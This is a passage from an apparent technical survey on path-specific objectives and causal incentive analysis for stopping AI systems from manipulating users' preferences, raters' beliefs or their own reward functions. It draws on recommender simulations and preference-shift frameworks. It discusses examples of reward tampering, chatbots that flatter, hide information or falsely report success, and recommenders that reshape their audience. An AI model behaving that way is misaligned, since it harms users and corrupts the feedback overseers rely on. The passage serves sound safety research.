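An ordinary reward-maximising agent barges, takes the short path and collects 10. Farquhar and colleagues also compute an "oracle" score, which represents what the designers really want and subtracts 11 for barging, so the ordinary agent scores −1. In a problem this simple, the designers could add the penalty to the reward, but the example stands in for problems where they would not know what penalty to write.

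The ordinary agent uses the person's position as a means to its reward. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, call this an instrumental control incentive. An agent has such an incentive on a variable X, given the observations o on which it bases its decision, if under every optimal policy π* some decision d satisfies

E_π*[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E_π*[U | o].

Here U is the total reward and X_d is the value X would have taken under decision d. U(X_d) is the total reward when X responds to d while everything else responds to the decision the agent actually made. In mediation analysis, the incentive is a natural indirect effect of the decision on the reward through X.

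In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the same definition by giving the agent two copies of its decision. One copy influences the environment only through X, and the other influences it in every other way. If the first copy can change the reward, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X.

To apply the test to the ice-cream agent, we hold its second action fixed as the short path. Its real first action is to barge, which leads to a reward of 10. If the copy that controls the person's position takes the short path instead, the person stays put, the second action achieves nothing, and the total reward falls to 0. The agent therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the person's position.

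The definition requires the full equations of the environment, but the causal graph alone can often rule an incentive out. *Agent Incentives* proves that a graph admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to the reward. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, illustrate this criterion with a lecturer who wants good test results and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects test results, so attendance meets the criterion. Illness among the students also affects attendance, and the lecturer might like to control it, but it does not meet the criterion because the decision does not affect it.

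"Admits" here means that some set of equations consistent with the graph would produce the incentive. The incentive is impossible without the path, but it may not exist even when the path is present, and the graph doesn't show how strong it is. In the ice-cream example, if the short path gave no reward, the graph would still contain the path through the person's position, but the agent would have no reason to barge.

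### The objective

Farquhar and colleagues use the graphical test as a design rule. They look for an objective whose graph contains no path from the action to the delicate state, Z. In a task with many steps, an action can affect the next delicate state directly. It can also affect the robust state, S, which then affects the delicate state one step later. From the present step onwards, they therefore delete the arrows from both actions and robust states to later delicate states. If they deleted only the arrows from actions, an action could still affect Z through S.

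The path-specific objective for an action a is its path-specific effect on the total reward along the remaining arrows, compared with a default action ā. The definition also requires a policy π for the agent's later actions, usually the one it currently expects to follow. Fixing π reduces a sequence of decisions to the single decision that the graphical test can handle.

Their Proposition 1 gives the objective a simple form. Write U(a, Z(ā)) for the total reward when the agent takes action a and then follows π, while the delicate variables take the values they would have had after ā. Once the arrows into Z are gone, every equation that uses the delicate state receives its value under ā. The path-specific effect is then

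U(a, Z(ā)) − U(ā, Z(ā)).

The second term is the same for every candidate action, so the agent can ignore it and choose the action that maximises the first. That first term is the nested counterfactual R(A, M(B)) from the length example, with the delicate state in place of the length and many time steps in place of one. Both halves of the calculation use the same random events. The distribution of Z(ā) across those events is what Farquhar and colleagues call the natural distribution of the delicate state.

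The edited graph has no path from the action to Z, so an agent that is optimal for this objective has no instrumental control incentive on Z. This differs from trying to keep Z constant. An agent told to keep the person's position constant would have a reason to stop them from walking away by choice, and an assistant told to keep a user's preferences constant would have a reason to interfere when the user reconsidered.

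The basic idea goes back to a 2016 post by Jessica Taylor, *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*. As Farquhar and colleagues describe it, Taylor's agent scores each decision as if the state on the unwanted channel followed the distribution that some natural decision would produce, then uses that counterfactual score to pick its real decision. Taylor mostly considered single decisions and did not separate robust from delicate state. Farquhar and colleagues extended the idea by considering how the two kinds of state interact over many steps and comparing ways to choose the natural distribution.

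### The calculation step by step

An agent with a simulator of its environment can compute the objective as follows.

1. Observe the current robust state s and delicate state z.
2. Generate the values z̄ that the delicate state would take at each later step under the default.
3. For a candidate action a, simulate the future with a as the first action and π choosing the rest. Wherever an equation calls for a later delicate state, use z̄. This includes the reward function and whatever π observes.
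4. Add up the simulated rewards, repeat with fresh random draws, and average the totals.
5. Score the other candidate actions in the same way and choose the one with the highest average. In training, use the score as the reward.
6. Carry out the action in the real environment, observe what S and Z have actually become, and start again.

In the ice-cream example, the simplest default holds the person where they are now. The long path scores 1. The short path achieves nothing because the person is in the way. Barging doesn't help, because the simulated person stays on the path. The agent therefore takes the long path and gets 1 from both the ordinary reward and the oracle.

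Farquhar and colleagues then gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so it occasionally barges by accident. When it makes its next decision, the person is already in the river. The calculation starts from that fact, so the agent takes the short path and collects 10.

| Agent | Behaviour | Ordinary reward | Oracle score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short path | 10 | −1 |
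| Path-specific | Takes the long path | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, 10% random actions | Takes the long path unless the person is already in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The extra 0.43 comes from the accidents. If a slip is equally likely to produce either of the two unintended actions, the agent barges in about 5% of episodes, and a direct calculation gives an average reward of 1.45 and an oracle score of 0.87, close to the reported figures. An agent that kept heading for the long path even after an accident would have an oracle score of about 0.45. By that measure, refusing to use the short path would only waste the ice cream, since the person would be in the river either way.

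This flexibility depends on step 6, in which the agent holds the person at their current position each time it decides. If it had held them at their position at the start of the episode, it would still have treated the short path as blocked even after the person had left it.

Renewing the starting point at every decision is less clearly desirable for a user's preferences. Suppose Alice's assistant accidentally weakens her interest in healthy food. Her changed preferences become the starting point for scoring its next reply, so soothing her may now score well. The assistant had no incentive to cause the change, but it adapts to it afterwards. The counterfactual reward functions described earlier avoid this by returning to the initial state for every calculation, but they also ignore real updates to her preferences.

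### What the delicate state stands for when people supply the reward

A learned reward depends on at least three things that a system might influence: what the rater believes, what the user wants, and the parameters of the reward function. Any of them can serve as Z.

| Delicate state | Influence to block | Value that the score uses |
|---|---|---|
| The rater's beliefs | A chatbot tells a user that a failed booking succeeded | What the user would have believed after an honest report |
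| The user's preferences | An assistant soothes Alice until she stops caring about healthy food | What she would have wanted with a more passive assistant |
| The reward parameters | An agent steers the feedback that trains its reward function | The parameters that the default policy would have led to |

If the booking chatbot's score uses the rating of a user who knows that the booking failed, the false report no longer earns a higher score. But the same choice of Z would be useless for a tutoring system, whose purpose is to change what people believe. Holding all of a student's beliefs at their default values would remove the reward for good explanations as well as misleading ones. The developer would have to separate the student's beliefs, for instance by holding their opinion of the tutor at its default while letting the tutor influence their knowledge of algebra.

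The choice of Z also affects how hard the simulation is. When Z is a set of reward parameters, researchers often assume that it affects the rest of the world only through the agent. This assumption doesn't hold for Alice's preferences, which influence what she eats and what she asks the assistant next. If those preferences are held at their default values, the simulator has to work out what Alice would eat and ask if she had never changed. The real Alice may behave differently by the time the assistant's plan takes effect.

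Developers also have to observe at least part of Z, and beliefs and preferences are hard to measure. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a designer who knows the hidden part of the state can do the calculation, so the agent need not observe everything itself. They consider deciding what belongs in Z a complicated ethical choice.

### Three ways to fill in the delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues offer three rules for generating z̄. Each uses the state at the time of the decision, s_t and z_t, to produce a value n steps later.

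| Rule | Value used for Z at time t + n | When it is usable |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | z̄ ~ p_π̄(Z_{t+n} ∣ s_t, z_t) | The developer can simulate the whole system under a trusted policy π̄ |
| State baseline | z̄ ~ p̂(z_{t+n} ∣ z_t, s_t) | The developer knows how the delicate state tends to change by itself |
| Fixed state | z̄ = z_t | The developer can record the delicate state and expects little change |

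The policy baseline is the most principled of the three. The developer chooses a policy π̄, runs it in the simulator from the current state, and records what happens to Z. In full, the distribution is

p_π̄(z_{t+n} | s_t, z_t) = Σ ∏ p(z_{t+i+1}, s_{t+i+1} | z_{t+i}, s_{t+i}, a_{t+i}) π̄(a_{t+i} | z_{t+i}, s_{t+i}),

where the product runs over the steps from i = 0 to n − 1, and the sum covers every sequence of actions and intermediate states that could lead to z_{t+n}. If the agent instead used the delicate states that its own actions produce, the calculation would return the ordinary reinforcement-learning objective. Counterfactual reward functions use a policy baseline with the reward function as Z.

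The state baseline replaces the simulation with a rule p̂ about Z alone, such as a forecast of how people's tastes change with age. Farquhar and colleagues treat it as a heuristic for developers who cannot simulate the whole system.

The fixed-state rule assumes that the state does not change. Current-reward-function optimisation applies this rule by freezing the reward function. *Agent Incentives* describes another example, in which a recommender system is rewarded for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The prediction has to leave out the effect of earlier recommendations, or the supposedly frozen opinions will contain the influence the developer wanted to exclude. Carey and colleagues suggest training the click model on data from users who each saw a single post.

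A made-up example shows how much the choice can matter. Let z be the weight Alice puts on healthy eating, between 0 and 1. She scores encouragement at z and soothing at 1 − z. Her weight is 0.60 today, and the assistant receives its score in four weeks. Encouragement would raise the weight to 0.70 by then, and soothing would lower it to 0.20. With a passive assistant, the weight would be 0.55 after four weeks. If left alone, it is forecast to fall by 0.02 a week.

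| Rule | Weight used | Encouragement | Soothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary objective | 0.70 after encouragement, 0.20 after soothing | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Policy baseline | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| State baseline | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Fixed state | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The ordinary objective favours soothing because it credits the assistant with the change in Alice's standard. All three baselines favour encouragement. But if the assistant received its score after eight weeks, the state baseline would use a weight of 0.44 and favour soothing, while the fixed state would still favour encouragement. Neither rule would give the assistant an incentive to change Alice's preferences, but how it treated her would depend on the developer's forecast.

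Whichever rule the developer picks, z̄ must not depend on the agent's action or on any later variable that the action affects. Suppose the developer estimated Alice's default preferences from a survey that she filled in after reading the assistant's reply. The reply could then influence the score through her survey answers, which would reopen the path through her preferences.

z̄ also should not depend on the policy being trained. The usual proofs that reinforcement-learning algorithms converge assume a fixed problem, and a baseline that follows the current policy changes the problem with every update. In the invented example, a policy that always soothes would produce a baseline weight of 0.20, under which soothing scores 0.80 and encouragement 0.20. A policy that always encourages would produce a weight of 0.70, under which encouragement scores 0.70 and soothing 0.30. Each policy would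 score best under the baseline it produced, so the starting point of training could determine which one the developer ended up with.

Decoupled approval uses a separate sample from the current policy as its baseline, so it needs its own argument that training goes in the right direction.

All three rules remove the instrumental control incentive even when they predict the delicate state badly. Their accuracy affects how closely the score matches the true path-specific effect, which experiments generally cannot identify over more than one time step.

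### Influence without an incentive

An agent with no incentive to influence Z may still influence it. In the ice-cream example, if there is no penalty for delay, pushing the person into the river and then walking the long way scores 1 under the path-specific objective, the same as walking the long way at once. Only a penalty for the wasted step gives the agent a reason to leave the person alone.

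*Agent Incentives* states that every optimal policy may affect a variable in the same way even when there is no instrumental control incentive on it. To address this limit, Carey (2024) adds a broader concept in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, the impact incentive, which covers an agent's tendency to influence a variable either as a means of gaining reward or as a side effect.

Adding a fourth action to the example shows the difference. The agent can now run along the long path, which earns 2 because less of the ice cream melts, but running always knocks the person into the river. With the person's position held at "on the path", running scores 2 and walking scores 1, so the agent always runs. It would earn the same 2 if the person stayed dry, so it has no instrumental control incentive on their position. But it does have an impact incentive, and the person ends up in the river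 as reliably as with the ordinary agent.

The path-specific objective can even make matters worse, because it blocks good reasons for caring about Z along with bad ones. Suppose the designers had included a penalty of 11 whenever the person was in the river. An ordinary agent would then score −9 for running and −1 for barging and taking the short path, so it would walk the long way, which scores 1. Under the path-specific objective, the reward function receives "on the path" whatever happens, so the penalty never applies and the agent runs. A penalty on running itself would still apply, because it doesn't depend on the person's position, but the designers would have to know in advance which acts cause the harm.

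The same thing can happen with human feedback. If a chatbot upsets a user, the bad rating the user gives it is useful information. A developer who puts the user's emotional state in Z removes that information along with any reward for manipulating the user's mood. The method therefore makes most sense where developers are more confident that the state can withstand incidental influence than they are in their own reward for it.

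Farquhar and colleagues expect stability to be a reasonable assumption for systems that designers can isolate, such as a reward function's implementation, and for systems that already withstand competing pressures. Their recommender simulation violates this assumption, since even random recommendations changed users' preferences. They also describe how a harmful side effect could become systematic. If the content that best fits a user's present interests also happens to radicalise people, a system that scores recommendations by those interests will still radicalise the user.

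Carey and colleagues similarly warn that removing the incentive to control one variable means little in practice if another variable can serve as a proxy for it, because an incentive to control the proxy may produce the same decisions. For example, protecting a user's stated opinions would achieve little if the system could still gain by changing the user's mood, which in turn changed those opinions.

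A further gap comes from analysing one decision while treating everything else as fixed. *Incentives from a causal perspective* gives the example of actor–critic training, in which one component, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, scores them. The actor's reward is the critic's score, and no path runs from the action through the state of the world to that score, so the actor has no instrumental control incentive on the state by the graphical test. Yet it behaves as if it had one, because the critic has learned to predict which actions lead to real reward.

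A frozen reward model that scores only the text of a reply has the same structure. The path from the reply to the score does not pass through a person, so by this test the policy has no incentive to manipulate a rater. But if the raters liked flattery, a model fitted to their ratings will reward it, and the policy will learn to flatter. To apply a path-specific objective here, developers would have to correct the ratings before fitting the reward model to them.

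## When the system changes what people want

If the delicate state is a person's preferences, a developer can score an outcome by the preferences the person had at the start, the ones they have now, or the ones they would have had without the system. Researchers have compared these options mainly in simulations of recommender systems, which choose the articles or videos people see. Recommenders are a good test case because they learn from clicks, and what people see affects what they click on later.

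### A recommender that can reshape its audience

A recommender judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve by learning more about its users or by making them easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies the second possibility in a small simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type has a loyalty score, which determines how often its members visit, and a level of interest in each type of article. Each step runs as follows.

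1. The simulator draws a user, and more loyal types are more likely to appear.
2. The recommender, a small neural network that sees the user's type, chooses an article type for the top position.
3. The user clicks on an article, usually one of a type that interests them.
4. The loyalty of that user type changes by 0.03 times its interest in the top article.
5. Its interest in that type of article rises by 0.003, and the simulator rescales its ten interests so that their squares sum to one.

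The fourth step represents people's tendency to stay with a service that shows them what they like. The fifth represents the illusory truth effect, in which exposure to a claim makes people more likely to believe it. Because of the rescaling, the other interests shrink when one grows. For instance, a user type with an interest of 0.6 in sport and 0.8 in politics would have interests of about 0.602 and 0.799 after one article on sport.

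Each recommender learns to predict the click that has just happened, so this part of the training doesn't reward it for changing its users. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training. Twenty recommenders train in parallel, each with its own copy of the users, and every ten steps copies of the most accurate fifth replace the least accurate fifth. A recommender is now more likely to be kept if its earlier choices happened to make its users easier to predict.

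Over 20 runs, this selection made the recommenders accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, a single user type usually dominated the audience. When recommenders of equal accuracy were compared, users' interests changed more with selection only above about 60% accuracy, which suggests that only fairly strong recommenders could benefit from changing their users. Accuracy was the measure of success throughout, so a developer can introduce this problem just by changing the training procedure.

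### Moving recommenders between audiences

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. At every step, each recommender moves to the next copy of the environment, and the users it has just influenced pass to a different recommender.

The first experiment used a simple game that an agent plays against its own past. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by half a unit now and raises it by a full unit at the next step, so an agent trained only on its immediate reward should never cooperate. But population-based training often produced agents that cooperated, because those that had cooperated earlier had higher scores at selection. With context swapping, the benefit of cooperating went to a rival, and cooperation fell almost to the level seen without selection. The main exception was a population of ten with selection at every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20%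 of the time.

Context swapping did not work in the recommender simulation. Krueger and colleagues suggest it failed because the copies diverge as their users change, so the best recommendations for one audience may be wrong for the next. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the rotation eventually brings each recommender back to an audience it has already influenced, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it.

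### Scoring recommenders by protected preferences

Farquhar and colleagues used the same simulation to test their path-specific objective, which scores an action as if the delicate state had followed its default course. They ran 20 environments for 2,000 steps, with selection every ten steps, and repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. Each step included ten recommendations instead of one, and each click earned a reward of 1. They treated users' interests, but not their loyalty, as delicate, reasoning that a service may win loyal users by serving them well but should not try to change their tastes.

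Ordinary training uses the users' real interests to calculate the score that determines which recommenders are kept. Each path-specific variant replaces those interests with a different set.

| Variant | Interests used in the score |
|---|---|
| Fixed state | The interests users had at the start |
| Policy baseline | The interests they would have developed under uniformly random recommendations |
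| State baseline | Interests calculated by assuming that each user type's favourite topic grows slightly at every step |

All three variants reduced the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, though the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy barely fell, and loyalty changed about as much as before. Each variant added less than 15% to the training time, partly because the researchers had written the rules by which interests change and so could compute the counterfactual interests directly.

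Context swapping seemed to work at first because constantly moving the recommenders between audiences slowed their learning, which slowed the drift. Later, the variety of audiences made the recommenders more accurate, and the drift increased.

None of these methods stopped the drift, and even random recommendations caused some. In this simulation, users always become more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender speeds this up by repeatedly showing each user the same topic, even when its objective doesn't reward changing their interests. Removing the incentive therefore does not make an unstable environment safe.

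The experiment also cannot show whether the remaining drift was harmful. In their ice-cream example, Farquhar and colleagues gave a score for what the designers really wanted. They gave no such score here because they did not know what desirable behaviour towards a user's preferences would be.

### Predicting a shift before deployment

In practice, a company does not know how its users' preferences change. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes learning this from records of past use, so that the company can forecast a new recommender's effect on them before deploying it.

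In their model, a user's preferences at time t are a vector u_t, each item is a vector x, and the value of an item to the user is the product x·u_t. The company sees the list of items it showed, s_t, and the item the user chose, but never the preferences themselves. To infer them, it has to assume a rule for how people choose:

P(x | s_t, u_t) ∝ P(s_t = x) exp(β x·u_t).

Here P(s_t = x) is how common the item is in the list, and β controls how consistently users pick what they like. A neural network reads a user's history and outputs probabilities for their next preferences. The choice rule turns these into a predicted click, and training adjusts the network until the predicted clicks match the recorded ones. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers use it to generate a list, sample a click from the model, add both to the history, and repeat.

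The experiments tested the method on simulated users, because nobody can check an estimate of a real person's preferences against the truth. The data consisted of 10,000 ten-step histories, including 7,500 for training. Preferences were directions on a circle, and all the users started near 130°. The users gradually moved towards preferences that they expected the recommender to satisfy. They also chose more predictably in some parts of the circle than in others, so a recommender could benefit from moving them to the more predictable parts.

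Carroll and colleagues define a few "safe" courses that preferences might take and treat large departures from them as suspect, rather than trying to define a harmful shift. One keeps preferences as they were at the start. Another, which they call natural preference shifts, is how preferences would develop under a random recommender. Ideally, they would like to know how people would change if they could see all the available content and had full control over their own development. Random recommendations are a stand-in that at least removes the influence of the recommender's objective.

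The penalised objective adds the value of the chosen items under the user's current, initial and natural preferences, with equal weights. The researchers trained each recommender either to look one step ahead (myopically) or to plan over a long horizon. The table gives average totals over 1,000 simulated users.

| Recommender | Value under current preferences | Under initial preferences | Under natural preferences | Sum |
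|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, ordinary | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, ordinary | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-horizon recommender had the highest engagement, but its users ended up choosing items that had negative value under both reference courses. The penalty brought the recommender much closer to those courses and reduced engagement by about 30%, a drop that Carroll and colleagues describe as slight. The penalised recommender's high total is weak evidence that it served users better, since it was trained to maximise that total.

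Those recommenders trained on the true simulated users. When the researchers trained long-horizon recommenders on the learned user model instead, the true totals were 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The learned model estimated these totals at 15.15 and 7.17. It ranked the two recommenders correctly, but its estimate for the one without the penalty was more than double the true total. It also estimated that this recommender's choices had a positive value under natural preferences (1.48), when the true value was negative (−1.83). A company that used this model would have picked the right recommender but underestimated the harm the other could do by this measure.

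Unlike a path-specific objective, the penalised objective also leaves the recommender with incentives to influence users' preferences. It still rewards engagement under current preferences, so the recommender can gain by changing them. The two reference terms also depend on what users actually choose, which gives the recommender a reason to hold their preferences near the reference courses. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a system trained only to minimise the distance from initial preferences would actively try to keep people as they are.

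### Eight ways to score a person who changes

Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare the possible choices of preferences in a single framework, the dynamic reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, rules for how actions change the state, and one reward function. The dynamic version adds the person's cognitive state θ, which includes their preferences, beliefs, emotions, and anything else in them that affects their evaluations. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world. A problem is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

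The main example is Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob gives a score of −100 to each step where the system shows him conspiracy theories and 10 to each step where it does nothing. If the system shows him conspiracy theories, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, who scores those same steps at 100 and −100 respectively. The totals over three steps depend on which preferences are used to score them:

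| Preferences that score each step | Never show the material | Always show it |
|---|---|---|
| Those Bob has at that step | 30 | 100 |
| Those he has at the end | 30 | 300 |
| Those he had at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Those he would have had without the system | 30 | −300 |

The last row uses what Carroll and colleagues call the natural shifts reward. It is the expected value, over the states and actions that the system's policy really produces, of

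Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),

where π_noop is a policy of inaction. Suppose that Alice, left alone, would have a 70% chance of still wanting healthy food in four weeks. Her health-conscious reward function would then count for 70% of the score at that point, whatever she had come to want with the assistant's help. This is close to a path-specific objective with inaction as its policy baseline. One difference is that the formula averages over θ separately at each step, whereas a path-specific objective uses the same random events for the real and default courses.

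Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. One of them, the privileged reward, uses a single reward function that the designer considers correct, so its results depend on the designer's choice. They apply the others to Bob and to several further cases:

- Derek, a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet but would be miserable as one. His assistant can encourage him.
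- A news site can show clickbait, which users enjoy at first but which destroys their trust in its recommendations.
- Diana is tired and on the couch. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want now but will be glad of once she has more energy.

| Objective | Bob | Derek | News site | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time: preferences at each step | Shows conspiracy theories | Leaves him alone | Shows news until the last step | Nudges |
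| Final: preferences at the end | Shows conspiracy theories | Encourages poetry until the last step | Shows news | Nudges |
| Initial: preferences at the start | Leaves him alone | Encourages poetry | Shows clickbait | Leaves her alone |
| Natural shifts: preferences without the system | Leaves him alone | Encourages poetry | Shows clickbait | Leaves her alone |
| Constrained: real-time, but preferences must follow their natural course | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Shows news | Leaves her alone |
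| Myopic: current preferences, one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Encourages poetry | Shows clickbait | Leaves her alone |
| ParetoUD: no possible self may lose compared with inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Shows news | Leaves her alone |

The natural shifts reward protects Bob but fails Derek. Without encouragement, he would never become a poet and would still want to be one, so each step of his unhappy new life still scores as a success. The reward fails the news site's users for a similar reason. If the site had shown them only news, they would still trust it and enjoy the occasional piece of clickbait, so their real disappointment is not counted. In both cases, the system changes people as a side effect of satisfying preferences they no longer have.

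Scoring by initial preferences has the same weakness and can also stop people from changing their minds. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of a user, Charlie, who currently endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them. Periodically retraining the reward model might not help, because a person kept in one state will express the same preferences again.

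The real-time objective can favour changes that the person never approves of. In another example, a person initially scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, they would score them at 25 and 20, so they prefer being left alone both before and after the change. The real-time objective adds the scores from before and after as if they were on the same scale. Leaving the person alone for two steps earns 5 + 5 = 10, while influencing them first and then leaving them alone earns 0 + 25 = 25, so the objective favours influence.

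A short planning horizon does not reliably avoid these problems. Planning only one step ahead rules out long campaigns of persuasion, but it also ignores delayed harms such as the loss of trust on the news site. Some systems also only appear myopic. Carroll and colleagues show that a recommender that repeatedly picks the video with the longest predicted viewing session and retrains on the results can converge to the same policy as a long-horizon planner, provided its predictions are accurate enough.

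### Identical numbers, opposite intuitions

Bob's case and Diana's have the same rewards and rules of change. In each, the person objects to the influence beforehand and approves of it afterwards. Most people would want Bob's system to leave him alone, but many would think Diana's trainer should nudge her. If both intuitions are right, no objective that depends only on the rewards and rules of change can give the correct answer in both cases.

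If Bob's later approval comes from false beliefs and Diana's from feeling better, a fuller description would distinguish the two cases, so one could object that the numbers are incomplete. Carroll and colleagues accept that the argument depends partly on this incompleteness, but they doubt that developers could elicit everything relevant and express it as rewards. A model fitted to Bob's and Diana's feedback could easily learn similar numbers for both.

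Another reply is that each person has a "true" reward function, which a better method would recover from their inconsistent feedback. Some philosophers appeal to what a fully informed and impartial observer would want. Carroll and colleagues are not sure that such a function exists, and they argue that developers could not recover it even if it does, because nobody can put a person into the ideal state of mind and no known model of human error is good enough to infer what the person would want in that state.

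A more practical suggestion is to ask people how they feel about the change itself. Alice expressed a preference of this kind when she told her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food. The framework cannot directly represent such preferences, because each reward function evaluates what happens in the world, not changes from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding a way to represent them. This might distinguish Diana's case from Bob's if Diana, even when tired, wants to become someone who exercises, while Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist. But it would let the earlier self veto changes that the later self might have good reason to welcome.

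### Is a world without the system a fair baseline?

The natural shifts reward, the constrained objective and ParetoUD all compare the system with inaction, which is hard to define for many systems. A news site, for example, has to show something. Carroll and colleagues use ordinary news as the default because a site that ranks articles by readers' votes would probably show it, but they call this choice somewhat arbitrary.

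Random recommendations can also change users' interests, as they did in Farquhar and colleagues' simulation. In Carroll and colleagues' 2022 experiments, users of the random recommender drifted away from the region that the trained recommenders pushed people towards. Part of the distance between a trained recommender and its "natural" baseline therefore comes from the baseline's own effect on users.

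The world without the system contains other influences. Without her assistant, Alice would still see advertisements for fast food, and her natural preferences would partly reflect them. The baseline is meant to stop the system from raising its score by influencing her, and it can do that without removing other influences. But it gives less assurance about outcomes, because an assistant scored by preferences that advertisers have shaped will work to satisfy those preferences.

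The hardest cases for the baseline are services such as tutoring and therapy, which are meant to change people. A system that must keep its users' preferences on their natural course cannot help users improve on that course. Carroll and colleagues list this as a weakness of both the natural shifts reward and the constrained objective.

They designed ParetoUD to allow some beneficial influence. A policy passes if every reward function the person could have rates it at least as highly as inaction:

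EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total reward under R_θ. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that no other passing policy improves on for some selves without making any worse off. In one example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but both prefer either career to staying stuck, so the system may encourage one of them.

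Under ParetoUD, the system does not nudge Diana, because her tired self objects. Carroll and colleagues reply that if no action passes the test, developers should ask whether to build the system at all. ParetoUD is a sensible rule where mistakes are serious or hard to reverse. But it gives every possible self a veto, including those that exist only because of tiredness or bad influence, and it treats inaction as acceptable however badly the person is doing.

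In the 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues offer a more modest defence. They present their list of safe courses as incomplete, say that a method based on it will penalise some harmless policies, and recommend a closer look at any recommender that departs far from those courses. Used this way, the baseline flags recommenders for review and does not have to define what is good for anyone. A developer who makes it part of the training objective relies on it much more heavily, because the system will then pursue whatever scores well against the baseline. That is easiest to justify for a service such as a search engine, which can do its job without changing what people want.

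### Chatbots that learn from approval

Developers make the same choice, usually without deliberating, when they train language models on human feedback. Labellers judge responses after reading them, so Carroll and colleagues liken standard RLHF to the final-reward objective, which gives a system the most freedom to gain reward through influence. Because training treats each response as a single step, they also describe it as a form of the myopic objective. On either reading, they would expect models to flatter, assume unearned authority and hide information, since each can win approval within one exchange.

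The chatbots that Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained on simulated user feedback behaved this way. The one in the therapy setting could raise its score by picking out the few users whose preferences already rewarded harmful advice, without changing anyone's preferences. A baseline that restores those users' natural preferences would not remove that reward.

False reports about bookings are easier to correct for because the user is wrong about a fact, so a developer can use the rating that a correctly informed user would give, as Carroll and colleagues suggest. There is no comparable standard for how much someone should care about their health, so in the therapy case the developer still has to decide whose judgement to use.

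## Identifying and estimating path-specific effects

After choosing which paths to block and what to substitute for the blocked variable, a developer still has to compute the score. The toy examples supplied every equation, so this took only arithmetic. With real users, the developer has records of what a system did and how people responded, and perhaps the results of some experiments. Even an unlimited amount of such data may not determine the score.

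### What observation and experiment can settle

A quantity is identifiable from a given kind of data if every causal model that has the same graph and reproduces the data gives it the same value. If two such models give it different values, more data of the same kind will not show which value is correct.

A developer can determine the effect of an ordinary intervention by experiment, for example by showing persuasive answers to randomly chosen raters to see how they respond. The nested counterfactual R(a, M(ā)), which combines answer a with the mediator's value under a reference answer ā, is harder to determine because a rater who has seen one answer cannot come fresh to the other. Malinsky, Shpitser and Richardson (2019) point out in *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects* that the do-calculus, the standard set of rules for deriving the effects of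 interventions from observed data, does not cover complex nested counterfactuals.

*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) gives a small example in which even the results of every possible experiment are not enough to identify a path-specific effect. We can recast it as a question about whether raters check a claim after reading a plain or a persuasive answer. Suppose there are three equally common types of rater and two competing models of how they behave.

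| Rater type | First model: checks after plain answer | First model: checks after persuasive answer | Second model: checks after plain answer | Second model: checks after persuasive answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |

Both models predict that two-thirds of raters check after a plain answer and one-third after a persuasive one. No experiment can tell the models apart, even though a third of raters in the first model check only if the answer is persuasive and no raters in the second do.

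### The mediation formula

Under some assumptions, ordinary data do determine the nested counterfactual. For a single action and a single mediator, the mediation formula is

E[R(a, M(ā))] = Σ_m E[R | a, m] P(m | ā).

The mediation formula takes the average score of answer a at each value of the mediator and weights those averages by how often each value occurs under the reference answer ā. The natural direct effect is this weighted average minus E[R | ā], and the effect through the mediator is E[R | a] minus the weighted average. If background facts w about the rater matter, the developer applies the formula separately for each w and averages the results.

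The formula needs three assumptions about confounding:

- No unmeasured factor influences both the choice of answer and the rater's belief or approval. A developer can ensure this by assigning answers at random.
- No unmeasured factor influences both belief and approval. Randomising the answers does not ensure this.
- The answer does not itself change any factor that influences both belief and approval.

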